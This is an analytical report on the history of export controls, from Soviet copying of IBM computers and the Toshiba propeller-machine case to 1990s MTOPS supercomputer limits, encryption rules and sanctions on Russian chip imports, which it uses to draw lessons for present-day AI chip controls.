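The embargo prevented the Soviet Union from importing Western computers on a large scale, so the country had to build most of its own. In the 1960s, rival ministries were producing machines that could not share programs or equipment such as disk drives. Soviet planners proposed a single family of compatible computers in 1966. IBM had announced such a family, the System/360, two years earlier, and it was already a great commercial success. The Soviet government decided to copy the System/360, and its Eastern European allies joined the project. The resulting computers were called the ES series, or Ryad.

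Some prominent Soviet computer scientists objected and wanted to develop a Soviet design such as the BESM or the Minsk. The strongest argument for IBM's design was software. IBM and its customers had written a vast number of programs for the System/360, and a compatible machine could run them. (Developers today prefer Nvidia's chips for much the same reason.)

Soviet-bloc engineers could copy such a computer without copying its circuits. Every program consists of coded instructions, such as "add these two numbers", and a computer's architecture defines what each code does. IBM published manuals describing its architecture, so the engineers could design different circuits, using parts they could make, that responded to each instruction in the same way. IBM's programs would then run on the new machine, sometimes after adjustments. The engineers needed more documents for later models, and in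 the 1970s the KGB had orders to get technical documentation for several versions of the System/370, IBM's next family.

Copying IBM's machines made a lag unavoidable. The first ES computers appeared in the early 1970s, seven or eight years after IBM announced the System/360. By then IBM had announced its successor, the System/370.

People have blamed the embargo, the copying and the planned economy for the Soviet lag in computing. The BESM-6, a scientific computer that Soviet engineers designed themselves, shows that the Soviet Union could design a good computer without IBM, but that its industry had trouble making many of them and had little reason to replace them. The machine was finished in 1965 and performed about a million instructions per second, which was respectable for its time. But the factory built only 355 of them and was still making them in 1987, 19 years after production began.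 A Western company probably couldn't have sold a computer that old, because competitors would have taken its customers. The bloc eventually built more than 15,000 ES machines, so copying at least helped with quantity.

The National Academies' chapter on Soviet acquisitions, *Evidence on the Technology Transfer Problem*, also puts much of the blame on the planned economy. It describes factory managers who avoided innovation because it might make them miss their production quotas, and institutes so secretive that they duplicated each other's work. It adds that dependence on outdated Western equipment may have widened the lag, particularly in computer science. The embargo made these problems worse by taking away the easiest remedy, buying good computers. But it is unlikely to have been the main cause of the lag, since even copied technology spread slowly through Soviet industry.

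### What the Farewell documents revealed

Western governments had little proof of how much technology the Soviet Union was collecting until 1981, when a KGB colonel, Vladimir Vetrov, began working for French intelligence under the code name Farewell. He photographed and supplied 4,000 KGB documents, according to *The Farewell Dossier*, an account by Weiss, a former US National Security Council official.

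The Department of Defense's *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology* (1985) made much of this material public. The paper is unsigned, but the CIA probably wrote it. Robert Gates, the CIA's deputy director for intelligence, wrote in a covering note (*Letter to (Sanitized) from Robert M. Gates*) that the recipient might find the "graphics and style familiar".

In one of the two programmes the paper describes, Soviet weapons designers asked for specific Western documents and equipment, and a government commission passed the approved requests to the KGB, military intelligence and other collectors. From 1976 to 1980, the collectors fully met more than 3,500 requests. The Soviets estimated that about 70% of the items were under Western export controls.

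Most requests in this programme were for one sample or one set of documents. For example, Soviet collectors obtained an American machine for testing memory chips, and engineers copied its design. The Soviets estimated that documents on the radar of the American F-18 fighter saved them about five years of development. Soviet engineers also made a modified version of Intel's 8080A microprocessor and gave it a similar part number.

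The National Academies warn that the Soviet officials who wrote these reports may have exaggerated their successes to impress their superiors. The commission budgeted about half a billion roubles a year for the programme, or 2.5 billion over five years, but even the research savings recorded in the reports came to only about 1.4 billion in that time. The savings figure covers only some of the acquisitions, and the collectors may not have spent the whole budget. Still, the programme seems to have been more useful for gaining time and better designs than for saving money.

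Much of this evidence also has little to do with the embargo. The National Academies judged that spying on classified work helped the Soviet military more than diverted goods did. Export controls were never meant to stop spying of the kind that obtained the radar documents.

The other programme is closer to today's chip smuggling. The Soviet foreign trade ministry and intelligence services bought large numbers of machines, legally and illegally, for direct use in factories. In one year in the early 1970s, they illegally obtained 30 machines for growing silicon crystals, 99 furnaces for treating wafers and 10 machines for aligning the patterns on them. By the early 1980s, the Soviet Union had acquired more than 2,500 major pieces of Western chipmaking equipment. The Department of Defense identified over 300 companies in more than 30 countries involved in diversions.

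### The VAX seizures of 1983

One of the most active dealers was Richard Mueller, a West German who at one point had more than 75 companies in Western Europe and the United States. Between 1978 and 1983, he supplied the Soviet Union with computers and chipmaking equipment worth at least several tens of millions of dollars.

In late 1983, Mueller's front companies in South Africa and West Germany bought seven large VAX computers made by the American firm Digital Equipment Corporation. Soviet engineers wanted the VAX because it could run software for designing chips. Swedish and West German authorities seized much of the shipment on its way east, but some of the equipment reached the Soviet Union. West Germany and the United States were still looking for Mueller in 1987.

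This kind of trade continued after the seizure. In July 1986, investigators uncovered another shipment of computers and related equipment, worth tens of millions of dollars, that had gone through Belgium to a Turkish buyer in Austria. Some components had reportedly already reached the Soviet Union. The National Academies thought customs inspectors had little chance of spotting such goods once they had left the original shipper. Other companies were better placed to notice a suspicious new customer, but the government rarely asked them.

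### Did Toshiba's machines make Soviet submarines quieter?

The most famous violation involved two firms in CoCom countries, Toshiba Machine of Japan and the Norwegian arms maker Kongsberg. In October 1980, the KGB told a Japanese trading company that it wanted a machine for making large ships' propellers. The trading company brought in Toshiba Machine, which agreed to supply milling machines that could move along nine axes, enough to cut the complicated curves of a propeller blade. Kongsberg supplied the computer controls and software. The machines reached the Soviet Union in late 1983 and early 1984, according to the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991).

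Kazuo Kumagai, who had worked for the trading company, exposed the sale, which became a public scandal in 1987. Japanese prosecutors charged two senior executives. In 1988, Congress passed a law that barred companies convicted of such a sale from the American market for two to five years.

A propeller makes noise partly because low pressure around its blades creates vapour bubbles, which then collapse. More accurately made blades can delay this, making a submarine harder to hear. *Finding Common Ground* states as fact that the Soviet Union used the machines to mass-produce quieter propellers, and that this substantially reduced America's ability to track Soviet submarines, but it gives no measurements of noise before and after.

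Judging by the dates, the machines probably did not start the improvement. Victor III submarines, which entered service from the late 1970s, were already quieter than earlier Soviet submarines. The first of the much quieter Akula class was launched in 1984, within months of the last delivery, and its designers had begun work in the 1970s. Submarine noise also comes from pumps, gears and turbines, not only from propellers. According to the Department of Defense, Soviet military intelligence obtained Western equipment for quieting submarines, including an instrument for analysing sound.

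The Soviet navy may also have had an unusually good reason to work on the problem. John Walker, an American who spied for the Soviet Union, gave it secret US Navy documents and codes for nearly two decades until 1985, and these probably showed how easily the Americans could follow Soviet submarines.

Most plausibly, the machines helped a programme that was already under way, by letting a shipyard make accurate propellers faster and more consistently. That would still have been valuable, but nobody has shown how much of the later quieting came from the machines, and the claim that they caused it is probably wrong.

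### Attempts to measure the gap

American officials and advisers reached noticeably different conclusions about how much Western technology had helped the Soviet Union.

| Assessment | Soviet position |
|---|---|
| Department of Defense, 1985 | The West's lead in microelectronics had fallen from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 |
| National Academies, 1987 | About 5–10 years behind in most dual-use technology, and not closing the gap; the US was ahead in 13 of 20 military fields in 1986 |
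| National Academies, 1991 | At least 5–10 years behind in most key technologies; the US was ahead in 15 of the 20 fields in 1990 |

A 1983 American intelligence estimate agreed with the Pentagon, finding that Western technology had been a major factor in Soviet advances in microelectronics and computers since the early 1970s (CIA, *Declassification Review of NIE 11-12-83, Volumes I and II*). The Pentagon was campaigning for tighter controls at the time, which gave it a reason to emphasise Soviet gains. But the two views conflict less than they seem to, because the Soviet Union could have caught up considerably in chipmaking during the 1970s and then stopped gaining, while remaining further behind in other fields.

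The Pentagon also commissioned an estimate of how much money stolen technology had saved the Soviet Union and cost the West. The National Academies' panel and the experts it consulted found both the method and the results unconvincing. *Findings and Key Judgments of the Panel*, a chapter of the panel's report, concludes that a full comparison of the embargo's costs and benefits was not feasible. Companies hadn't recorded the sales they lost, and nobody could reliably estimate what a given machine was worth to the Soviet military.

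None of these assessments could separate the embargo's effect from that of the planned economy. The microelectronics figures are perhaps the best clue. If they are right, the gap halved in the decade when the Soviet Union was buying chipmaking equipment in bulk, partly under the looser controls of détente. Lack of equipment must therefore have held back the Soviet chip industry, and a stricter embargo in the 1970s would probably have kept it further behind.

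A technological lead also didn't always mean better weapons in the field. The National Academies note that many Soviet weapons were as modern as the West's, because Moscow gave its armed forces priority and Western weapons often used older technology than civilian products did.

### Samples, machines and an industry

On the whole, Soviet smugglers were better at supplying samples and single machines than at supplying an industry. A sample of an advanced chip is of limited use because making more depends on the factory and its processes as well as the design. A National Academies panel pointed out that American firms needed considerable time to start production in their own foreign subsidiaries, even with every detail of the process available. It therefore thought losing a few units of most products did little military harm.

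It made an exception for what it called keystone equipment, machines that make other products. A few of these can affect a whole line of production, as the propeller machines probably did. The panel's example was a set of precision grinders for ball bearings, which the Soviet Union had bought legally. Legal trade also supplied entire factories. Western companies built the Kama River truck plant, whose trucks the Soviet army later used in Afghanistan.

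The 2,500 chipmaking machines are the main evidence against this lesson, because smugglers and legal sellers together did supply a good part of an industry. But the machines aged while Western manufacturers kept replacing theirs. The Department of Defense expected copying to get harder as chips grew more complex, because engineers would have to trace hundreds of thousands of connections and master the manufacturing steps behind them. It thought this might widen the gap again.

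### Where the comparison with AI chips breaks down

A smuggled AI chip can train models as soon as someone installs it, without anyone having to copy it, and a few thousand make a cluster. The Soviet Union struggled to turn samples into production, but that is little comfort to a government worried about a few large training runs. Smugglers have probably brought hundreds of thousands of chips into China, and these provide a lot of computing power even if Chinese manufacturers learn nothing from them. CoCom also never had to deal with anything like today's remote rental of chips.

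The Soviet experience is a better guide to chipmaking equipment. A lithography machine is keystone equipment in the same sense as Toshiba's milling machines, since one machine prints patterns for very large numbers of chips. It also needs regular servicing and spare parts, which a seller can withhold. Only one company, ASML, makes extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, so a single government can block their export, an advantage CoCom rarely had.

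Products are easier to smuggle partly when they are sold in large numbers. The National Academies considered it impractical to control "technological commodities" such as personal computers and some memory chips, which companies everywhere made and sold in huge numbers. Supercomputers were much easier to control because they were few and expensive. AI chips fall between the two. Nvidia makes millions a year, and a box of them is easy to ship, but they are expensive and large clusters are hard to hide.

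China also differs from the Soviet Union in that its chipmakers and AI developers compete for customers and can use openly published research and software from all over the world. The National Academies blamed much of the Soviet lag on the lack of such competition and access. If the planned economy did more than the embargo to hold Soviet computing back, similar controls will probably have less effect on China, unless its dependence on a few foreign machines offsets these advantages.

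The United States has fewer formal partners now than it did during the Cold War. CoCom gave each member a veto, which slowed it down, but it also gave most of the important suppliers a common list. It closed on 31 March 1994, and its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, leaves each member to decide what it will license. Today the United States writes its own rules and then presses the Netherlands, Japan and others to follow.

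## Why were the limits on computer exports raised repeatedly in the 1990s?

The United States repeatedly raised its limits on computer exports because ordinary business computers kept reaching them. Between 1991 and 2002, the speed above which computers bound for China or Russia faced the strictest controls rose nearly a thousandfold. Buyers could also link permitted computers to do some of the work of a forbidden one. Industry pressure also contributed, and the last big increase came before the computers that were supposed to justify it were available.

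### Measuring a computer in MTOPS

In 1984 the United States and Japan, the main makers of supercomputers, agreed to control exports of them jointly. At first they used a list of the ten or so fastest models. In 1991 they replaced the list with a threshold of 195 million theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), as Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart recount in *Building on the Basics* (1995), a Stanford study for the US government.

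To rate a computer, an official took the peak rate at which each processor could do arithmetic, weighted it by the length of the numbers, and combined the results for all the processors in the machine. The weight was:

weight = 1/3 + (length in bits ÷ 96)

The MTOPS formula counted a 64-bit operation in full and a 32-bit operation as two-thirds. Today's measure for AI chips, TPP, also adjusts peak speed for the length of the numbers. Officials could calculate an MTOPS rating from a specification sheet without running any software. But two machines with the same rating could perform very differently, because the formula took little account of memory or internal connections.

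From 1996 the rules sorted countries into four tiers. Tier 1, mostly Western Europe and Japan, could buy freely, while tier 4, which included Iran and Iraq, could buy almost nothing. The table shows the limits for tier 3, about 50 countries including China, Russia, India and Israel. The first two figures are older definitions of a supercomputer. Most of the later figures appear in *Export Controls* (2000) and *Export Controls* (2002), two reports by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress.

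| Date | Limit for civilian buyers (MTOPS) | Limit for military buyers (MTOPS) |
|---|---|---|
| June 1991 | 195 | 195 |
| February 1994 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| January 1996 | 7,000 | 2,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | 6,500 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | 12,500 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 190,000 |

The final limit amounts to 190 billion operations per second. A single H100 does about 5,000 times as many, though on shorter numbers.

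In 2006 the government replaced MTOPS with the weighted teraflop, as GAO notes in *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006). The new measure counts trillions of 64-bit operations per second and multiplies the total by 0.9 for vector processors, which apply one instruction to a whole row of numbers, or by 0.3 for other types. Traditional supercomputers used vector processors, which usually turned more of their peak speed into useful work. The new limit was 0.75 weighted teraflops, so a machine built from non-vector processors could reach 2.5 trillion operations per second without a licence.

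### How ordinary machines reached the limits

By 1995, a workstation with one processor could match a single-processor Cray supercomputer from the late 1980s. Manufacturers had started putting many such processors into one box, and businesses bought these machines for databases and accounts. Silicon Graphics sold one with up to 36 processors, and Cray one with up to 64. A customer could buy a small, legal version and plug in more processor boards later without the manufacturer knowing. Goodman and colleagues concluded that money was the main obstacle to getting a fast computer this way.

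The limit rose 127-fold between February 1994 and January 2002, mostly because standard machines came to have more processors, not just faster ones. Doubling in speed every two years would make processors only 16 times faster in eight years. In August 2000 the fastest mass-market processor was rated at 3,000–4,000 MTOPS, at least twice the 1994 threshold for a supercomputer. A 6,100-MTOPS processor was due that autumn, and a computer with four of them would be rated at about 24,000 MTOPS.

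When Apple launched the Power Mac G4, a desktop computer costing from $1,599, on 31 August 1999, it advertised that the government classed the machine as a supercomputer and barred its export to more than 50 countries. A television commercial showed it surrounded by tanks. The claim was probably exaggerated. Four weeks before the launch, a rule from the Bureau of Export Administration (1999), as the Bureau of Industry and Security was then called, had raised a tier 3 limit from 2,000 to 6,500 MTOPS. The G4 must have been below 6,500, since no mass-market processor exceeded 4,000 even a year later. But it did exceed 2,000 MTOPS, and exporters still had to notify the government before selling anything above that level to a tier 3 country.

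Congress had created the notification requirement in 1997, after American computers were found at Russian nuclear weapons laboratories. If any of three government departments objected within ten days, the exporter needed a licence. The same law required the president to justify each new limit, and changes to the notification level took effect only after about six months. New ordinary desktop computers could become obsolete while the government was still processing a change.

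### Raising the limit in advance

Officials set limits that allowed for machines that didn't exist yet. The Bureau of Export Administration (1996) justified its January 1996 rule by pointing to computers that would be widely available within two years. The August 2000 limit of 28,000 MTOPS was just above the 26,000 expected from eight-processor machines by early 2001.

This was reasonable if the forecasts were good, but GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) criticises the 1996 decision for relying on the Stanford study, which in GAO's view did not show that the computers were uncontrollable. Goodman and colleagues' forecasts were fairly accurate, however. They predicted that uncontrollable machines would exceed 16,000 MTOPS before the end of the decade, and the machines expected in late 2000 and early 2001 were faster than that.

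The increase to 190,000 MTOPS in January 2002 is much harder to defend. The administration told Congress that ten companies would soon be selling servers with 32 of Intel's Itanium processors. In May, GAO found that only one of the ten, Unisys, was making such a server. Several of the others had no plans to, because they saw no market for it. A computer industry coalition had asked for the increase, and officials largely relied on what companies told them and did not study foreign availability themselves. The increase therefore let American companies export a class of machine that hardly anyone else could supply.

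The United States could raise its limits without its allies' permission. The Wassenaar Arrangement, which replaced CoCom in 1996, had 33 members by 2002, including Russia. They agree on common lists of weapons and dual-use goods by consensus, but no member can veto another's sale. At the time of the American increase, Wassenaar's list still classed computers above 150,000 MTOPS as very sensitive. State Department officials warned that acting alone could make it harder to reach agreement on other controls. But the other members accepted a higher level that December, and the United States then raised its own control-list level from 28,000 to 190,000 MTOPS in 2003, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *White House Announcement of February 3, 2006*.

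### What clusters could and couldn't do

A cluster is a group of ordinary computers joined by a network, with software that divides a job among them and collects the results. By early 2000, clusters of readily available parts had reached about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the limit the government set that August. Twenty of the fastest mass-market processors would together have had roughly that rating. GAO gives an example of clustering from a research centre in India, a tier 3 country, and quotes a government weapons laboratory's warning that ignoring clusters created "a false sense of security". GAO concluded that controls on individual machines were ineffective.

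Controlling the software would not have been easy either, since some of it was free on the internet. Lindahl (2001), who worked in high-performance computing, pointed out in a mailing-list post, *Fact Sheet on Export Controls on High Performance Computers*, that the government did not control a common package for building clusters, even though Iraq could use it to build a machine above the limit.

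But a cluster's combined rating says little about how well it handles a particular task. In a weather simulation, each computer calculates one part of the atmosphere and has to exchange results with its neighbours at every step. Suppose the calculation takes 10 milliseconds and the exchange takes 1 millisecond on a supercomputer. The processors then spend 91% of their time calculating. The networks of 1995 were 10 to 100 times worse than a supercomputer's internal links, according to Goodman and colleagues. If the exchange takes 100 milliseconds, the processors calculate for only 9% of the time. (Slow communication also limits AI training across distant sites today.)

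Goodman and colleagues found that clusters also did badly at simulating shallow water and at solving large systems of equations that are hard to divide. They worked very well when the parts of a job hardly needed to communicate, as in image analysis, some simulations of fluid flow, and any problem that a user must solve many times with different data. For many tasks, about 16 linked workstations could match a more tightly integrated machine. But a cluster would be too large and use too much power for a ship or aircraft.

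Clusters were also harder to run than to build. Officials at Los Alamos, another weapons laboratory, told GAO that without a manufacturer's software, people had to schedule hundreds of jobs and move the data by hand.

American officials never agreed on what clusters meant for the controls. In 2002 the State Department argued that clusters had made fast computers impossible to control, while a Defense Department analysis from October 2001 had concluded that a cluster could not match a single high-performance machine. Both could be right about different tasks. GAO's verdict in 2000 was therefore too sweeping, and GAO itself noted in 2002 that the higher limit would let countries buy computers they had found difficult to build.

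### A test for a workable limit

Goodman and colleagues tried to find a sounder basis for choosing a limit. In their view, computer controls make sense only if three conditions hold: some important military work needs fast computers, some hostile country would be able to do that work if it got them, and the computers have features that let governments control them.

They derived a range for the limit from these conditions. The bottom is the speed of the best computer that a restricted country can make, or can buy without governments being able to track it. A limit below that only costs exporters money. The top is the lowest speed above the bottom that an important military task requires. A higher limit would let the country buy a computer fast enough for that task.

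Whether governments can track a computer model depends on how many units exist, how large and expensive they are, who sells them, and how easily owners can upgrade them. Manufacturers' estimates of how many units make tracking difficult ranged from about 200 to several thousand. Goodman and colleagues assumed that a popular model became uncontrollable two years after its launch, by which time many units had been sold and a second-hand market had developed.

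For the top of the range, they asked people who did military computing for the smallest machine that would do each job. The answers for mid-1995 left a narrow gap:

| | Speed (MTOPS) |
|---|---|
| Best uncontrollable computers, mid-1995 | 4,000–5,000 |
| First group of military tasks, including radar imaging and the design of underwater listening devices | From about 7,000 |
| Best uncontrollable computers, forecast for late 1996 or 1997 | About 7,500 |
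| Second group, including military weather forecasting | From about 10,000 |

A limit between 5,000 and 7,000 MTOPS would therefore work in 1995, but by 1997 computers that could not be controlled for export would be fast enough for some of the first group of tasks. The speed a task requires never rises, because a computer that has done the task once can do it again, and better algorithms often reduce the speed required. The controls can stay useful only if new or larger tasks emerge, so Goodman and colleagues recommended reviewing the limit every year.

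By 1995, many tasks no longer required a computer whose export could be controlled. Nuclear weapons design and codebreaking had been the main reasons for restricting computers, but the basic work in both now ran on machines that anyone could get. In *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy*, Goodman, Wolcott and Homer (1998) found that controls were still viable but much weaker. They had trouble finding tasks that were extremely important, likely to interest a hostile country, and impossible without a computer whose export could be controlled.

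The second condition is the weakest part of the analysis. Goodman and his colleagues asked the government which countries could use fast computers for which military purposes, and received few answers. GAO was still complaining in 2002 that nobody had done this work. So the government knew fairly well when a limit had become unenforceable, but had little idea what it gave up by raising the limit.

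### Does the test work for AI chips?

AI chips look almost uncontrollable when judged by the features that Goodman and colleagues listed. They are small, cost tens of thousands of dollars each instead of millions, and reach customers through server makers and other intermediaries. Nvidia sells millions a year, and a buyer can always add more to a cluster. The scale of smuggling into China is what one would expect from such a product.

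However, AI chips have far fewer suppliers than computers had in the 1990s. At that time, dozens of companies sold computers built from mass-market processors, and engineers in India and elsewhere could buy the same processors and build their own. Today a handful of companies design the leading AI chips, and nearly all of those companies depend on TSMC to manufacture the chips.

Buyers' needs are also different. A military laboratory in 1995 could wait two years until export controls could no longer restrict the computer it needed, because its task would still be worth doing. An AI developer trying to match the best models can't wait as easily, since its rivals will have moved on to newer chips. If the purpose of the controls is to keep China behind, the top of the range rises along with the leading models. But a limit meant to block one particular ability will lose its effect over time,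 as the computer limits did.

If the test is applied literally, the main American limit, a TPP of 4,800, is already too low, because Huawei's Ascend 950 has a TPP of about 8,000 and its 910C about 12,600. But in 1995 a single fast computer could do the job, whereas training a leading model takes tens of thousands of chips. The bottom of the range should therefore be the total computing power that China can get without American permission. Meituan has shown that a training run of 10^25 FLOP is already below that level. A run of 10^27 FLOP in 100 days would take most of the 910Cs that Huawei is thought to have made in two years.

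This also changes the argument for selling China chips similar to those it can make itself. In the 1990s, selling a computer that a buyer could easily get elsewhere added little to the buyer's abilities. AI chips are now in short supply, so every sale adds to the number China has. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) objects to the H200 sales for this reason, saying they increase the quantity of high-end chips available to China.

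### Encryption and the control of software

The United States government was also losing an argument over export controls on encryption, which scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. Until 1996 the State Department licensed exports of encryption software as munitions. Intelligence and police agencies wanted to keep strong encryption away from people whose messages they needed to read. Software companies argued that foreign customers would buy from someone else, and civil-liberties groups argued that publishing code was speech.

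The usual compromise was to export software with weaker encryption. Netscape's web browser used 128-bit keys in the United States but 40-bit keys abroad. There are about a trillion possible 40-bit keys, and in August 1995 a French researcher found one in eight days by trying them on about 120 workstations and a few larger computers. Trying every 128-bit key would take about 3 × 10^26 times as long as trying every 40-bit key. Clusters are ideal for testing keys because each computer can search its own share without communicating with the others.

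Strong encryption had already spread. In 1991 Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released a free encryption program called PGP, and copies soon appeared abroad. Prosecutors investigated him for three years, then dropped the case. Because the rules did not cover printed books, supporters later published the code on paper, shipped it to Europe and scanned it. In May 1999 a federal appeals panel ruled that encryption source code could be protected speech, but the court later agreed to rehear the case. In January 2000 the government let companies export ordinary commercial encryption of any strength to most of the world, usually after a single review.

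Computer controls weakened over a decade, but a control on published software can fail with the first leak, because one copy of PGP could supply every user in a country at almost no cost. With smuggled computers, each new buyer had to find another machine. Mass production made computers hard to track, but a government could still make large numbers of the fastest ones expensive and slow to get.

Export controls on AI can apply to both chips and model weights. The weights of a trained model are a file, so a single theft or public release can put them beyond any export rule, however many chips the training took. The AI Diffusion Rule's planned control on weights exempted those that developers had already published. Chip controls still have some effect after a leak, because serving a large model to millions of people takes a lot of hardware, whereas the encryption program PGP ran on any home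 computer.

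## What do the sanctions on Russia show about controlling chips?

Trade records show that Russia lost a good part of its supply of electronics and pays much more for the rest. Yet its missile production roughly doubled between 2022 and the end of 2023, by the Ukrainian government's estimate, and the missiles contained Western chips that were banned from sale to Russia. Sceptics of chip controls often cite this as proof that the controls don't work, but the missile factories get enough chips because they need only a tiny share of those that still arrive.

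### The rules of February 2022

The main American rule took effect on 24 February 2022, the day of the invasion. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Sanctions Against Russia Under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR)* (2022) required a licence to send Russia anything in seven categories of the control list, including electronics, computers, telecommunications and navigation equipment. The Bureau would refuse nearly all applications.

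The rule also covered many goods made outside the United States. Under its two "foreign direct product" provisions, a chip made in Malaysia, for example, falls under American law if its maker used certain American technology, software or equipment and the seller knows the chip is going to Russia. Most chip factories use American equipment, so the rule gave the United States legal authority over much of the world's chip production. The rule exempted 32 countries that had promised similar controls.

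One of these provisions applied to sales to anyone in Russia, but left out foreign-made goods too ordinary to appear on the control list. The other included ordinary goods, but only when the buyer was on a list of military organisations. Neither covered ordinary foreign-made goods sold to other Russian buyers, which was a significant gap because weapons contain many ordinary parts.

The allies later agreed on a shared list of "common high-priority" goods, which are found in Russian weapons or used to make them. The list had 45 customs codes in September 2023 and now has 50, in six tiers, from integrated circuits to computer-controlled machine tools. Altogether, Western countries banned exports of goods that had made up 36% of the value of Russia's imports before the war, according to *Trade Sanctions* (Egorov, Korovkin and colleagues, 2025).

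### What investigators found inside the weapons

*Silicon Lifeline* (Byrne, Somerville and Byrne, 2022), a report from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, is the best-known study of the weapons themselves. Researchers spent months in Ukraine examining 27 Russian weapons and other military systems that Ukrainian troops had captured, shot down or found abandoned. They identified at least 450 different foreign components, of which 317 apparently came from American companies (Euromaidan Press, *Some 450 foreign-made microelectronic components identified in Russian weapons recovered in Ukraine*, 2022).

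Many of the parts were old and general-purpose. A photograph in the BBC's *Tighter export controls on electronics could hamper Russia's war effort* shows a Texas Instruments chip dated 1988 on a circuit board from a cruise missile. RUSI's *Russian weapons in Ukraine powered by hundreds of Western parts, report says* (2022) notes that many of the components also appear in household goods such as microwaves, which export controls don't cover.

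The RUSI study shows how heavily Russian weapons depended on foreign chips, but it shows very little about the sanctions, because Russia must have built most of this equipment before they began. A Ukrainian government database, which listed 2,797 parts by January 2024, is somewhat better evidence. *Challenges of Export Controls Enforcement* (Bilousova, Hilgenstock et al., 2024) reports that 72% of those parts came from American companies and only 4% from Chinese ones. The specialists who take the weapons apart had seen no clear sign of Russian or Chinese components replacing advanced Western ones. So Russia hadn't found good substitutes for Western chips, and apparently hadn't been forced to settle for worse ones.

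### How far imports fell and recovered

Bilousova and colleagues, most of them at the Kyiv School of Economics, also analysed Russian customs records of individual shipments of the high-priority goods and of a wider set of components they considered critical to Russia's arms industry.

| Period | High-priority goods, monthly average | Wider set of components, monthly average |
|---|---|---|
| January 2021–February 2022 | $1.04 billion | $3.21 billion |
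| March–July 2022 | $0.57 billion | $1.69 billion |
| August–December 2022 | $1.04 billion | $2.41 billion |
| January–October 2023 | $0.93 billion | $2.29 billion |

By 2023, Russia's imports of high-priority goods were only 10% below their average before the sanctions, and even that figure overstates the effect of the controls. Russia had stockpiled these goods in the last three months of 2021, importing $1.59 billion a month. Excluding those months, the average before the sanctions was about $0.89 billion a month, slightly less than in 2023.

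Newer figures suggest a much larger and longer fall. Risinger and Hilgenstock (2026), in *Russian CHP Imports Tracker*, a July update from the same school, find that the value of high-priority imports has been down by more than half for an extended period. China's share of these imports has risen from 25–30% before the war to 75–85%, and direct shipments from the sanctioning countries have almost stopped.

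However, the two sets of figures come from different records. Russia no longer publishes detailed trade data, and the customs records available unofficially have been incomplete since 2023, so the newer studies use other countries' reported sales to Russia. Those countries have a reason to hide the trade. The April edition of *Russian CHP Imports Tracker* (Risinger, Talalaievskyi and Hilgenstock, 2026) acknowledges that this method systematically undercounts evasion.

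The undercount may be particularly bad for chips. In the exporters' records, Hong Kong is Russia's largest source of integrated circuits, but its sales hardly make up for the roughly $20 million a month that the Netherlands alone supplied in 2021. But Russian customs records for 2023 show semiconductor imports averaging $206 million a month. Differences between the two categories probably don't explain most of the gap.

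Imports of high-priority goods are therefore probably still below their pre-war level, but by less than half. *The Effects of Economic Sanctions on Russia* (Simola, 2026) gives some support for this. For five selected goods on the list, including processors, transistors and printed circuits, it found that the value of imports fell between 2021 and 2024 in both the Russian and the foreign records.

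Estimates of how much lost trade Russia replaced also depend on the counting method. *Decision to leave* (Chupilkin, Javorcik and colleagues, 2024) uses customs records up to the end of 2023 to track goods by trademark, so a Western-branded chip from a Hong Kong dealer still counts as Western. Direct trade in Western brands fell by about 70%. For industrial and dual-use goods, trade through dealers in neutral countries replaced roughly a fifth of the loss and other brands replaced another 23–40%, leaving about 40–57% unreplaced.

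*Working Around Sanctions* (Emlinger and Lefebvre, 2025) is more pessimistic about the controls. It finds that countries outside the sanctions fully replaced the lost volume for 73% of strategic products, those on the high-priority list. But this figure counts every product equally, however much of it Russia buys, so there could still be a large overall shortfall.

### What Russia pays

Import values can hide a fall in quantity. Between 2021 and 2024, the value of Chinese ball bearings sold to Russia rose by 76% while the quantity fell by 13%, as Ma (2025), in *Despite their ‘no limits’ friendship, Russia is paying a nearly 90% markup*, reports from a Bank of Finland study. The price per bearing therefore doubled:

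1.76 ÷ 0.87 ≈ 2.0

By the same arithmetic, if high-priority goods cost 50% more in 2023 than before the war, a 10% fall in value would be a 40% fall in quantity.

Several studies, including the Bank of Finland's *From sanctions to price surges* (Korhonen and Simola, 2025), have tried to measure the increase. Their results vary mainly because they compare different things.

| Study | Comparison | Result |
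|---|---|---|
| Chupilkin and colleagues | Western brands against neutral brands of the same product | About 25% extra increase |
| Korhonen and Simola | Chinese sanctioned goods sold to Russia, 2021 and 2024 | Up 87% |
| Emlinger and Lefebvre | Strategic products before and after the invasion | Up 122% |
| Risinger and Hilgenstock | What Russia pays China against what China's other customers pay, 2025 | About 300% higher |
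| Risinger and Hilgenstock | What Russia pays all suppliers against world prices, most of the war | Less than 50% higher |

A premium of 300% means that Russia pays four times as much as other customers. Some of the premium may reflect different goods, since one customs code can cover both cheap and expensive models. Russia also already paid China a premium in 2021. But all the studies find that Russia pays more. Emlinger and Lefebvre attribute most of the general rise in import prices to sellers' profit margins. The new suppliers were usually cheaper than the old ones, and freight and insurance added only about 3% on average, though far more for strategic goods.

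Export controls have made it more expensive for Russia to equip its factories with machine tools, but they have not kept the machines out. Machine tools are the only tier of the list in which Russia has increased its imports since the controls began, according to Risinger and Hilgenstock. Russia used to buy most of them from the sanctioning countries, and by 2025 it was paying China a premium of close to 300%.

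### Pressure on banks

In December 2023, President Biden signed an order that let the US Treasury punish foreign banks for handling payments for Russia's arms industry. Losing access to the dollar system would cost a bank far more than it could earn from a few Russian customers, so the order gave the US influence over countries that had never joined the sanctions.

India's trade with Russia shows how quickly a warning to banks could work. In 2023, India sold Russia at most about $10 million a month of one tier of goods, which includes electronic components and navigation equipment. Those sales reached $69 million in June 2024 and $137 million in August, then fell to $7 million in September. The US Treasury had reportedly sent a warning to Indian banks in July. Risinger and colleagues think the warning was the main cause of the fall, although the Indian and Russian governments were also trying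 to balance their trade.

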